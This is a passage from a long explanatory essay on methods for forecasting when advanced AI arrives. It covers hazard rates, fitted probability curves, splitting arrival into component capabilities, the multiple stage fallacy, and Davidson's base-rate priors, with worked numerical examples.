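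Forecasters can cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. Organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership secret. A forecaster may also ignore a useful fact because the other team might not know it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

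That answer works for facts but not for differences of judgement, which account for most disagreement about AI. The Good Judgment superforecasters all read Carlsmith's report and still disagreed widely. A forecaster who thought arrival by 2070 was 90% likely, but guessed that the other team's median would be near 70%, would earn more by answering 70%. The organiser would then learn what forecasters expect the consensus to be, but not what they believe themselves. Asking for both figures, as the persuasion tournament did, records the forecaster's own estimate, but only the prediction about other people can be rewarded immediately.

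Reciprocal scoring also cannot correct an error that both teams share. The tournament's superforecasters, for instance, mostly underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run. Under reciprocal scoring, a member who expected the higher cost would have lost money by saying so. Karger and colleagues guard against shared bias by choosing people with excellent forecasting records, but those records come from questions that resolved within months.

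## From a few stated probabilities to a figure for every year

Forecasters seldom give more than three points each, such as the years by which they think arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Someone planning for 2030 needs probabilities for the years in between, and can get them only by assuming the shape of the curve through those points, which the forecaster usually has not stated.

Let F(t) be the cumulative probability for year *t*. The survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that it has not. The annual hazard compares survival at the end of a year with survival at its start:

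h(t) = 1 − S(t) / S(t − 1)

In the other direction, the chance of getting through several years without arrival is the product of (1 − h) for each of them.

### One probability and a constant hazard

Carlsmith's 65% leaves a 35% chance that APS systems are still not feasible in 2070, 49 years after he wrote. If the hazard h is the same every year, (1 − h)⁴⁹ = 0.35, so h = 1 − 0.35^(1/49), or about 2.1%. Dividing 65% by 49 gives 1.3%, the average probability of arrival per year.

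A constant hazard of 2.1% a year implies a 17% chance by 2030. Carlsmith's figure for 2030 was about 20%, so his two estimates imply a hazard of about 2.4% a year up to 2030 and 2.0% a year afterwards. That is close to constant, but the second rate is an average over 40 years, and the yearly rates within that period could follow almost any pattern.

Hardly anyone thinks the hazard is constant. A constant hazard suits radioactive decay, because an atom that has lasted a century is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one. But AI developers build on earlier work, and their resources grow at a changing rate. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that the chance of AI per year is now "very elevated" because developers are increasing computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. If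 some unknown amount of computing power is enough, they are more likely to reach it in a year when they increase computing power by more. The essay's author doubts that computing power is all that is missing, and admits to having almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

Shulman's argument also implies that the hazard will fall when growth in computing power slows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this to happen after 2030. According to Web Directions' *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he thinks AGI will either arrive within a fairly short period, such as this decade, or become much less likely in any given year.

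Some current forecasts have this shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if progress is as fast as technically feasible. Counting from August 2026, the hazard is about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year from then until 2035.

The hazard can also fall simply because the forecaster is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose the forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. The hazard for the first year is the average, 5.5%. If 20 years pass without arrival, the 10% hypothesis has become unlikely, and the hazard for the next year is 2.2%.

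### Three points and the years between them

In their final answers, from May 2023, the Good Judgment superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by January 2043, 40% by January 2070 and 60% by January 2100.

| Period | Survival at start | Survival at end | Average share per year | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2043 | 100% | 88% | 0.61 points | 0.65% |
| 2043–2070 | 88% | 60% | 1.04 points | 1.41% |
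| 2070–2100 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 points | 1.34% |

The share per year falls by more than a third after 2070, mainly because AGI has already arrived by then in 40% of the possible futures. The hazard barely changes, so the drop doesn't imply that the group expected progress to slow.

These hazards are averages for each period. Within a period, the only constraint is that the cumulative probability can't decrease from one year to the next. All of the 12% could belong to 2024 or to 2042, so the group's answers are consistent with any probability of AGI by 2030 from zero to 12%.

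The simplest way to narrow this down is to join the points with straight lines, which spreads each period's probability evenly over its years. The usual alternative is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. A gamma curve has a density proportional to t^(k−1)e^(−t/θ), where *t* is the wait in years. If *k* is 2, for example, it describes the wait for two breakthroughs in succession, each with the same constant hazard. A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, as it roughly does when many uncertain factors multiply together:

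F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, μ sets the median wait and σ sets the spread.

Fitting these curves to the superforecasters' points, with waiting times measured from May 2023, gives the following probabilities of AGI by the start of each year. The fourth curve allows a 20% chance that AGI never arrives.

| Method | 2030 | 2035 | 2043 | 2070 | 2100 | 2150 |
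|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 4.0% | 7.1% | 12% | 40% | 60% | No figure |
| Gamma (k = 1.6, θ = 47.5) | 2.7% | 6.3% | 13% | 38% | 61% | 83% |
| Lognormal (μ = 4.09, σ = 0.95) | 1.0% | 4.3% | 12% | 40% | 60% | 78% |
| Gamma levelling off at 80% (k = 2, θ = 28) | 1.9% | 5.2% | 12% | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The methods nearly agree for 2043, but their figures for 2030 differ by a factor of four. The lognormal curve gives the lowest figure because it allows very little chance of a wait much shorter than the typical one. A "superforecasters' probability for 2030" taken from such a curve mostly reflects the choice of curve, so it would be better to ask forecasters about 2030 directly.

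The lognormal curve also fits the three points best. Its hazard rises to about 1.4% a year in the 2060s and then declines, much like the hazards calculated from the group's answers. The hazard of a gamma curve with *k* above 1 keeps rising. But three points are too few to show which curve better describes what the group believed.

### Who has used which curve

The smooth curves in the AI Impacts surveys are gamma curves. Grace and colleagues fitted them in 2016 by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities. The later surveys used the same method. Respondents entered numbers and did not see the curves.

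Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, objects that nobody has justified this choice. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Least squares makes the problem worse because it gives an error of five percentage points the same weight near 99% as near 50%. When a gamma curve can't match all three answers, it tends to match two and miss the 10% or 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which makes the odds hundreds of times higher.

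Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, and tried several other standard curves. The combined forecast hardly changed. He does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable. Using gamma curves therefore has little effect on the survey's headline dates, but it can seriously misrepresent what a particular respondent believed.

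An analyst can also use only the stated points. Levermore (2023) did this when he scored the 2016 survey, and often had to round down. If a respondent gave 10% for one year and 50% for a later one, rounding down would keep the probability at 10% until the later year. Levermore acknowledged that this made the experts look more conservative than they were.

AI 2027 used lognormal curves for many of the inputs to its model. The forecasters gave an 80% interval for each of these inputs, and the median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. For example, Eli Lifland estimated how long a task AI would have to complete on a standard set of tests to count as a superhuman coder. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years of human work, which gives a median of 10 years. The mean is over 10,000 years, because a small chance of very large values raises the average far above the median.

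### Allowing for "never"

Gamma and lognormal curves both approach 100% eventually, so they assume that AI of the specified kind is certain to arrive. A forecaster who doubts this can multiply the curve by a ceiling:

F(t) = c × G(t)

Here *c* is the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year *t*, if it ever does. The gamma curve with a ceiling of 80% fits the superforecasters' points to within one percentage point, and the lognormal curve without a ceiling fits them slightly better. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether the group thought AGI might never arrive, and an organiser who wants to know would have to ask them directly.

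In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years. They found that the exact number made no difference to their results, because a curve that stretches over 100 million years is practically flat for the next few centuries.

Answers of "never" can greatly change the average of the years respondents give. Adamczewski reports that respondents' median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, while the mean was 784,000. A single "never" among 1,000 answers adds 100,000 years to the mean. If one forecaster's probability curve levels off below 100%, its mean date is undefined, and if it levels off below 50%, it has no median year either.

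### Most likely year, median and mean

AGI can't arrive before tomorrow, but it can be delayed indefinitely, so most forecasts have a long right tail. On the lognormal curve fitted to the superforecasters' answers, the most likely year for AGI is 2047, the median is 2083 and the mean is 2117. The curve gives only about a 17% chance that AGI arrives by 2047. The gamma curve has almost the same median, 2084, but its mean is 2099. The choice of curve affects the median less than the mean here because the group's answers lie on both sides of the median.

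Under a constant hazard, the most likely year of arrival is always the next one, because arrival in any later year requires that AI not arrive in any year before it. Spreading Carlsmith's 65% this way makes 2022 the most likely year, 2054 the median and 2068 the mean.

Slower growth in resources lengthens the late tail of the distribution further. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much of them advanced AI requires covers more years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander mentions a possible shortage of computing power around 2028 as one cause of delay. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

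Detailed scenarios tend to leave such delays out. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* compares them to a project estimated at four months from a list of its steps, but at six months with allowance for setbacks. If each setback is unlikely, a scenario that always takes the most likely next step will include none of them. But with ten steps and a 10% chance of delay at each, the chance of no delay is only 35%.

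This caused confusion about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose scenario has AI automating AI research in 2027. That year was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that day that the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, or most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to portray what was most likely, though one could debate whether that means the median or the mode.

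Many readers took 2027 to be the team's central estimate. When the forecasters published a new model at the end of 2025, news outlets compared its results with that year. TechCentral.ie, for example, wrote that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". AI Futures Project objects in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with a new figure of a different kind. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a result that used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved only about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030, while Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035.

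The team had disclosed its medians. In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one of the scenario's authors argues that a most likely year is a fair choice if it isn't far out in either tail and the forecasters are open about it. But few people who hear a year also hear which statistic it is. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened.

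A median year would still not show the spread, so Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve. He combined the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, but he prefers to say that the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and probably (80%) will be by 2103.

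## Splitting arrival into component capabilities

Instead of asking when APS systems will arrive, a forecaster can ask separately about advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and then combine the answers. The definition invites this, because a system that lacks any one of the properties is not an APS system. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the years in which someone can first afford to build a system with each property, then

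T(APS) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

Arrival may come later than the last component, because a single system has to have all three.

### Bounds on the combined probability

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced capability an 80% chance of being affordable by a certain year, gives planning and awareness 90% each, and assumes that someone can put all three in one system once they exist. The chance of an APS system by that year then depends on how much overlap there is between the scenarios where each capability is missing.

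| How the components are related | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| No two are ever missing in the same future | 60% |
| Independent | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65% |
| Planning and awareness are missing only where capability is missing too | 80% |

In the first row, failures of 20%, 10% and 10% add up to 40%, and they cannot add up to more. In the last row the two smaller failures sit inside the largest. For any three probabilities, the limits are

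P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2 ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of the three

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The middle row matches Carlsmith's 65% only by coincidence, since he judged feasibility as a whole. If it is doubtful whether anyone could combine the properties in one system, that becomes a fourth component, and giving it 95% lowers the minimum from 60% to 55%.

A forecaster can name 2040 as the median arrival year for each of the three properties and still think an APS system unlikely by then. Each property would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but the chance of having all three by then could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how they are correlated. If they are independent, it is 12.5%.

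Dependence between the components matters little when only one of them is in doubt. If capability has a probability of 80% and the other two components 98% each, the probability of all three must lie between 76% and 80%. The agents of 2026 arguably meet a lenient reading of planning and awareness, so on that reading a forecast for APS systems is little more than a forecast for advanced capability. A forecaster who requires planning in Garfinkel's stricter sense, or a system that routinely weighs its own power, still has to estimate how strongly the properties are correlated.

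### Whether the properties arrive together

Some dependence comes from shared causes. More computing power and more money should make all three properties arrive sooner, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay them all. These shared causes alone make 65% too low for the invented example, unless something else makes the properties less likely to arrive together.

Carlsmith gave reasons for a more direct connection, although he was discussing why people would want to build APS systems. Running a successful experiment or selling a product seems to require choosing actions by their likely results. Training on large amounts of internet text, which was standard then and still is, makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. A developer who only wants good text prediction might get planning as a by-product, perhaps without being able to tell.

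He also distrusted arguments that a machine would need some ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it. People had often made such arguments, and his impression was that the arguments had a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, managed with little broad understanding of what is going on, though driving had seemed to require it.

Modular systems make it harder to say whether advanced capability comes with planning, though they don't necessarily weaken the connection. Carlsmith imagined automating a chief executive's work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into tasks. No single system pursues the company's earnings, but together they plan with strategic awareness. Whether planning accompanies capability in this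 example depends on whether the network counts as one system.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares treated planning as almost inseparable from difficult engineering. His example was a model trained to predict the positions of atoms in an enzyme. If it is rewarded for average accuracy, it will mostly learn to predict atoms in the middle, though only a few at the binding site matter to someone designing a molecular machine. To produce a working design, a system must somehow focus on the questions that matter for the result, which Soares would call planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith was sympathetic but wondered whether such a system might resemble a squirrel, which buries nuts for the winter but takes no other steps to help it survive. If so, the system could be very capable at one kind of design and never apply its planning to anything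 else.

Soares thought awareness was easier to separate from capability. He gave roughly even odds that if people used powerful AI to end the period of greatest danger, that AI would be strategically aware.

The way companies now build their leading models suggests that the three properties are strongly dependent. Companies train a model on a vast range of text, which supplies knowledge of governments, money and computers, and then train it further to complete long tasks, which rewards planning. A model that reaches advanced capability this way will usually already have planning ability and strategic awareness. A system that can only hack might reach advanced capability without the other two, but this would only delay an APS system until a general model caught up. The dependence should therefore be weaker in a forecast for 2028 than in one for 2070, which leaves decades for catching up.

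### Chains of conditional probabilities

A forecaster can build the dependence into the calculation by asking about each component on the assumption that the earlier ones have arrived:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the invented example, suppose that planning is 98% likely if advanced capability has arrived, and that awareness is 99% likely if advanced capability and planning have both arrived. The chance of all three is then 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 78%. Someone who mistakenly uses the original 90% figures for these conditional probabilities gets 65% again, and so estimates the chance of no APS system at 35% instead of 22%.

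Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this mistake and two related ones in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. People also overlook alternative routes, so they treat a step as necessary when it isn't. And they are reluctant to give any step a very high or very low probability, so adding steps drives the product towards zero. For example, ten steps at 80% each give a product of only 11%.

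His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which implied a chance of less than 2% of winning the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%, according to the reference article *Multiple stage fallacy*. The low starting figure may have been reasonable, but Silver's estimates for the last stages didn't account for how much stronger a candidate Trump would have to be to reach them.

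The formula is an identity, so it is always true, and "fallacy" is an odd name for using it. Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people not to reason this way at all. His other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got as far as trying would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

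Kaufman admitted that his first version had included so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%. He also granted that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes vividly enough to learn from it. But he pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Those businesses can measure each rate from thousands of past visitors, whereas a forecaster of APS systems has no past cases to measure. The comparison therefore supports the method of multiplying probabilities more than it supports the guessed probabilities being multiplied.

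Carlsmith anticipated much of this, warning that his six-premise argument might understate the connections between premises, depend too much on the number of premises, and miss other routes to the same outcome. In an appendix he reduced the six premises to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that things would go well. He doubted that this protected much against these problems, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He added that a short argument can hide steps that all have to happen.

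Soares used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had answered quickly and had not fully corrected for the multiple stage fallacy. The number of premises evidently explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%, because here both men answered the same three questions.

All of Carlsmith's versions keep the timing premise as a single estimate of 65%. Splitting it could easily have changed that number. A forecaster who was unwilling to go above 80% for any of the three properties and treated them as independent would get at most 51%, without having learned anything new about AI.

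Adding up modest probabilities for many routes to advanced AI can lead to the opposite mistake of making arrival look nearly certain, especially if most of the routes would fail for the same reason.

### An estimate of 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), has the most extreme result of multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as, roughly, AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper lists ten events and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

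| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
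| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1%, the last five to 38%, and all ten to 0.4%. At about the same time, the Good Judgment superforecasters gave a 12% chance that AGI, similarly defined, would arrive by January 2043, which is 30 times as high. Sanders had worked at OpenAI and finished near the top of several forecasting competitions, so inexperience does not explain the difference.

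Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small product. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover every plausible route and that their probabilities were properly conditional. For example, they would have given the growth of chip production a probability well below 46% if they had not been assuming success with algorithms and costs. They invited readers to substitute their own figures and predicted that few would get above 10%. Reaching 10% requires the ten factors to have a geometric mean of about 79%, while theirs have a geometric mean of 58%.

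Critics replied that several of the factors measure the same underlying progress. Better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, and AI that is good at research would help to design robots and chips. Such factors can also make up for one another. For example, a system that needs a tenth of the computing power can succeed with far fewer chips. Suppose success requires the sum of five independent quantities to exceed its average, and each quantity is equally likely to be above or below its own average. The chance of success is about one half, but requiring every quantity to exceed its average would reduce it to 1 in 32. The criticism applies only in part, because the paper allows for very efficient algorithms when it estimates running costs. It doesn't apply to the three APS properties, since planning can't compensate for missing strategic awareness.

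Another objection was that the paper's five derailments are all shocks that would stop AGI, and it allows for none that would bring AGI about. One critic proposed three: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and a surge of investment. If each has a 5% chance of making AGI arrive by the deadline when it otherwise wouldn't, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. One author agreed that including such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. But 14% is probably too high on the paper's other assumptions, because if AGI was going to miss the deadline by decades, it would take an enormous shock to make it arrive in time.

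By late 2026, AI had solved long-open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, so the 60% estimate for the algorithms now seems low, though "nearly all valuable work" still includes physical tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had cited driving and radiology as jobs that were harder to automate than people expected. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which weakens the driving example, but they took well over a decade to develop, which supports the paper's caution about speed.

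The learning factor depends on the type of work. It reflects a concern that AI would have to learn many tasks by trial and error in the real world, which developers can't speed up just by adding chips. A computer can simulate a game of Go and score the result, whereas a company developing self-driving cars has to put cars on roads. Mathematics and programming are more like Go, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, and AI has advanced fastest there. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon AI could teach children to swim, because a computer can't simulate and score swimming lessons the way it can a game of Go.

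The paper's 16% for running costs relied on a high estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, and the paper considered Cotra's estimates of the computing power required too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's estimates fit the progress made since 2020. That is a reason to raise the 16%, although the judgement rests partly on how far AI still seems to have to go.

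None of the five derailments had stopped AI progress by the end of 2026. If their combined risk is the same every year, three and a half years without one have raised the chance of avoiding them all until 2043 from 38% to about 45%.

Raising the factor for algorithms to 90% and the factor for learning to 80% gives a total of 1.2%, and raising the factor for running costs to 80% as well gives 6%. The factors for robots and chips then limit the total. But those two factors are supposed to be conditional on cheap AGI that learns faster than people, so anyone who has become more optimistic about such AI should also consider how it would affect engineering and investment. If that raises both factors to 90%, the total is 18%. Two people could therefore agree on every software factor and still differ threefold in their totals, depending on how fully they account for this condition when estimating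 the factors for robots and chips.

Very little of the 0.4% estimate applies to APS systems, which don't need good robots or a price of $25 an hour. Multiplying only the paper's original probabilities for algorithms and for avoiding the five derailments gives 23% by 2043. Even this figure is for a stricter standard than Carlsmith's, because the paper required algorithms that could learn almost any human task.

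### Choosing which components to ask about

A tree of conditional questions avoids one weakness of a chain, because it also records what happens after a "no". If U is the final outcome and I is an earlier event that may indicate it,

P(U) = P(I) × P(U given I) + P(not I) × P(U given not I)

The second term covers routes that bypass I. It is zero by definition when I is one of the three APS properties, but it may be large when I is an engineering milestone.

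In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find events worth putting in such a tree. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their own estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if it did or did not happen.

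The team ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on both how likely an event is and how much it would change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives APS systems a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and measures a question's value by how much its answer is expected to improve the Brier score. If an event has a 40% chance of happening by 2030, and would move the forecast to 80% if it happened and 30% if it didn't, the expected improvement is 0.06. An event with a 2% chance might move the forecast to 99% if it happened and 49% if it didn't. The two forecasts are again 50 points apart, but the expected improvement is only 0.005, because the event will almost certainly not happen.

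McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their interview questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions.

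These ratios are based on how much eight people expected to learn about extinction. A platform question about human-machine parity scored 0.14% of the maximum possible value, while an interview question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. Either question might score much higher if the final outcome were the arrival of APS systems, so anyone who wants components for a timing forecast would have to repeat the exercise with that outcome. The platforms also had not been trying to find informative questions, which made their questions easier to outscore.

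The forecasters also made their conditional estimates very quickly, and people may not revise their forecasts as they predict they will. This is Yudkowsky's first problem again, but here the institute can measure it by checking, when the first questions resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. Interviewing more than 20 people is expensive, so the team suggests shorter interviews with one or two questions each, or using language models to help write them.

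### Scores for the components of general intelligence

Component scores show which abilities AI already has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities, based on a psychological theory of human cognition, and weights each at 10%. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing, speed and several forms of memory. A score of 100% represents the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

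GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At the same rate of improvement, the total would reach 100% in early 2029. The total is a poor guide to when AI will have every component, though, because it can rise for years while one ability doesn't improve. GPT-5 already had the maximum score in mathematics but scored close to zero for storing new long-term memories. If memory storage stayed at zero and every other ability were perfect, the total would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system like that to a person with amnesia. Arrival under their definition, as for APS systems, depends on whichever ability takes longest to develop.

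The ten abilities don't correspond to Carlsmith's three properties. A system that could not hear might still outperform every human at research and understand what control of a data centre would let it do. Long-term memory is harder to do without, since a system that forgets what it learned last week will struggle to carry out a plan that takes months. Developers can partly make up for poor memory by letting the system keep written notes, so a low score for the model alone may understate what the whole system can do.

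## Estimates from base rates and from computing power

Carlsmith based his 65% partly on two models by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. One starts from how long ambitious research projects usually take, and the other from how much computation advanced AI might need. Both turn a few inputs into a probability for each year, so a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much the forecast changes.

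### AI research as a series of failed trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) describes someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether it has produced AGI, but nothing else. Davidson asks what probability of AGI this person should assign in 2021. By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

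The simplest version of his model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/m, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1 / (m + n)

Davidson's central value for m is 300. He counts 64 failed years up to 2020, so the chance for the following year is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

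363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by then. In general, the chance of success within the next k trials is k / (m + n + k − 1). Someone using m = 300 in 1956 would therefore have estimated a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years.

Setting m to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects it because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

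If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/300 (m = 300), 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. On this model, the long record of failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off, although people often say it shows that AGI must be. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have a more basic reason to think it would take many centuries.

### Counting effort instead of years

Far more AI research happens in a year now than in the 1960s, so Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, which gives it roughly two and a half times as many trials. The 64 failures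 become about 159 and the 16 future trials about 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8%.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. For this, Davidson had to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

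These inputs give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about the first 27 tenfold increases in computation, starting from what a dollar could buy in 1956. About 18 of those increases had happened by 2020. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. The model gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving by then if the largest training run costs $100 million, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion. He raised his central figure for this version to 15% after considering later start dates and estimates based on biology.

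| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the versions, Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely before 2020. His central estimates for the probability of AGI are 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%).

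### Which projects resemble AGI, and when the trials began

The forecast depends most on m, and Davidson considers all his arguments for its value fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant comparison is with other technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. Allowing for that, he gives such a project a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, which corresponds to m = 300.

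Other comparisons give different values. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that he puts the annual chance of AGI below 1/130. Mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He has the best data for this comparison, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5–9% probability of AGI by 2036 if each year counts as one trial, and he accepts that others could reasonably choose a different range.

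One could also object to starting the count in 1956, since people have tried to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. Starting in 5000 BC adds almost 7,000 failures and cuts the forecast from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson replies that very little technological progress happened in an ancient year. When he weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is about 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%. The start date matters more if the initial chance of success is set higher. With an initial chance of 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 12% to 19%.

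The model also assumes that AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year, which is hard to believe if AGI requires many breakthroughs. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires 100 independent achievements and kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because more of the 25% fell in later decades. This result assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many of the 100 achievements remain.

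Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of how capable AI already is. In 2021 he thought this made the model's near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. Cautiously relying on historical base rates rather than speculation used to lead to late dates, but in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) doubts that it still does.

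Turning Davidson's forecast for AGI into one for APS systems requires another estimate. Programs that can do virtually any cognitive task should be able to plan and to answer questions about power, but one program might do the planning and another answer the questions. They would also only have to match the best humans, whereas Carlsmith requires AI to outperform them at some tasks. And APS systems could arrive without AGI. Suppose a forecaster accepts 20% for AGI by 2100 and thinks APS systems are 95% likely to be feasible if AGI exists. To reach Carlsmith's 65%, even by 2100, the forecaster would have to think APS systems were 58% likely to become feasible without AGI. Carlsmith must have given much more weight to other evidence.

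### Computation borrowed from biology

Cotra's 2020 model, known as biological anchors, asks when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". This is a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Epoch AI summarises the method, which has four steps:

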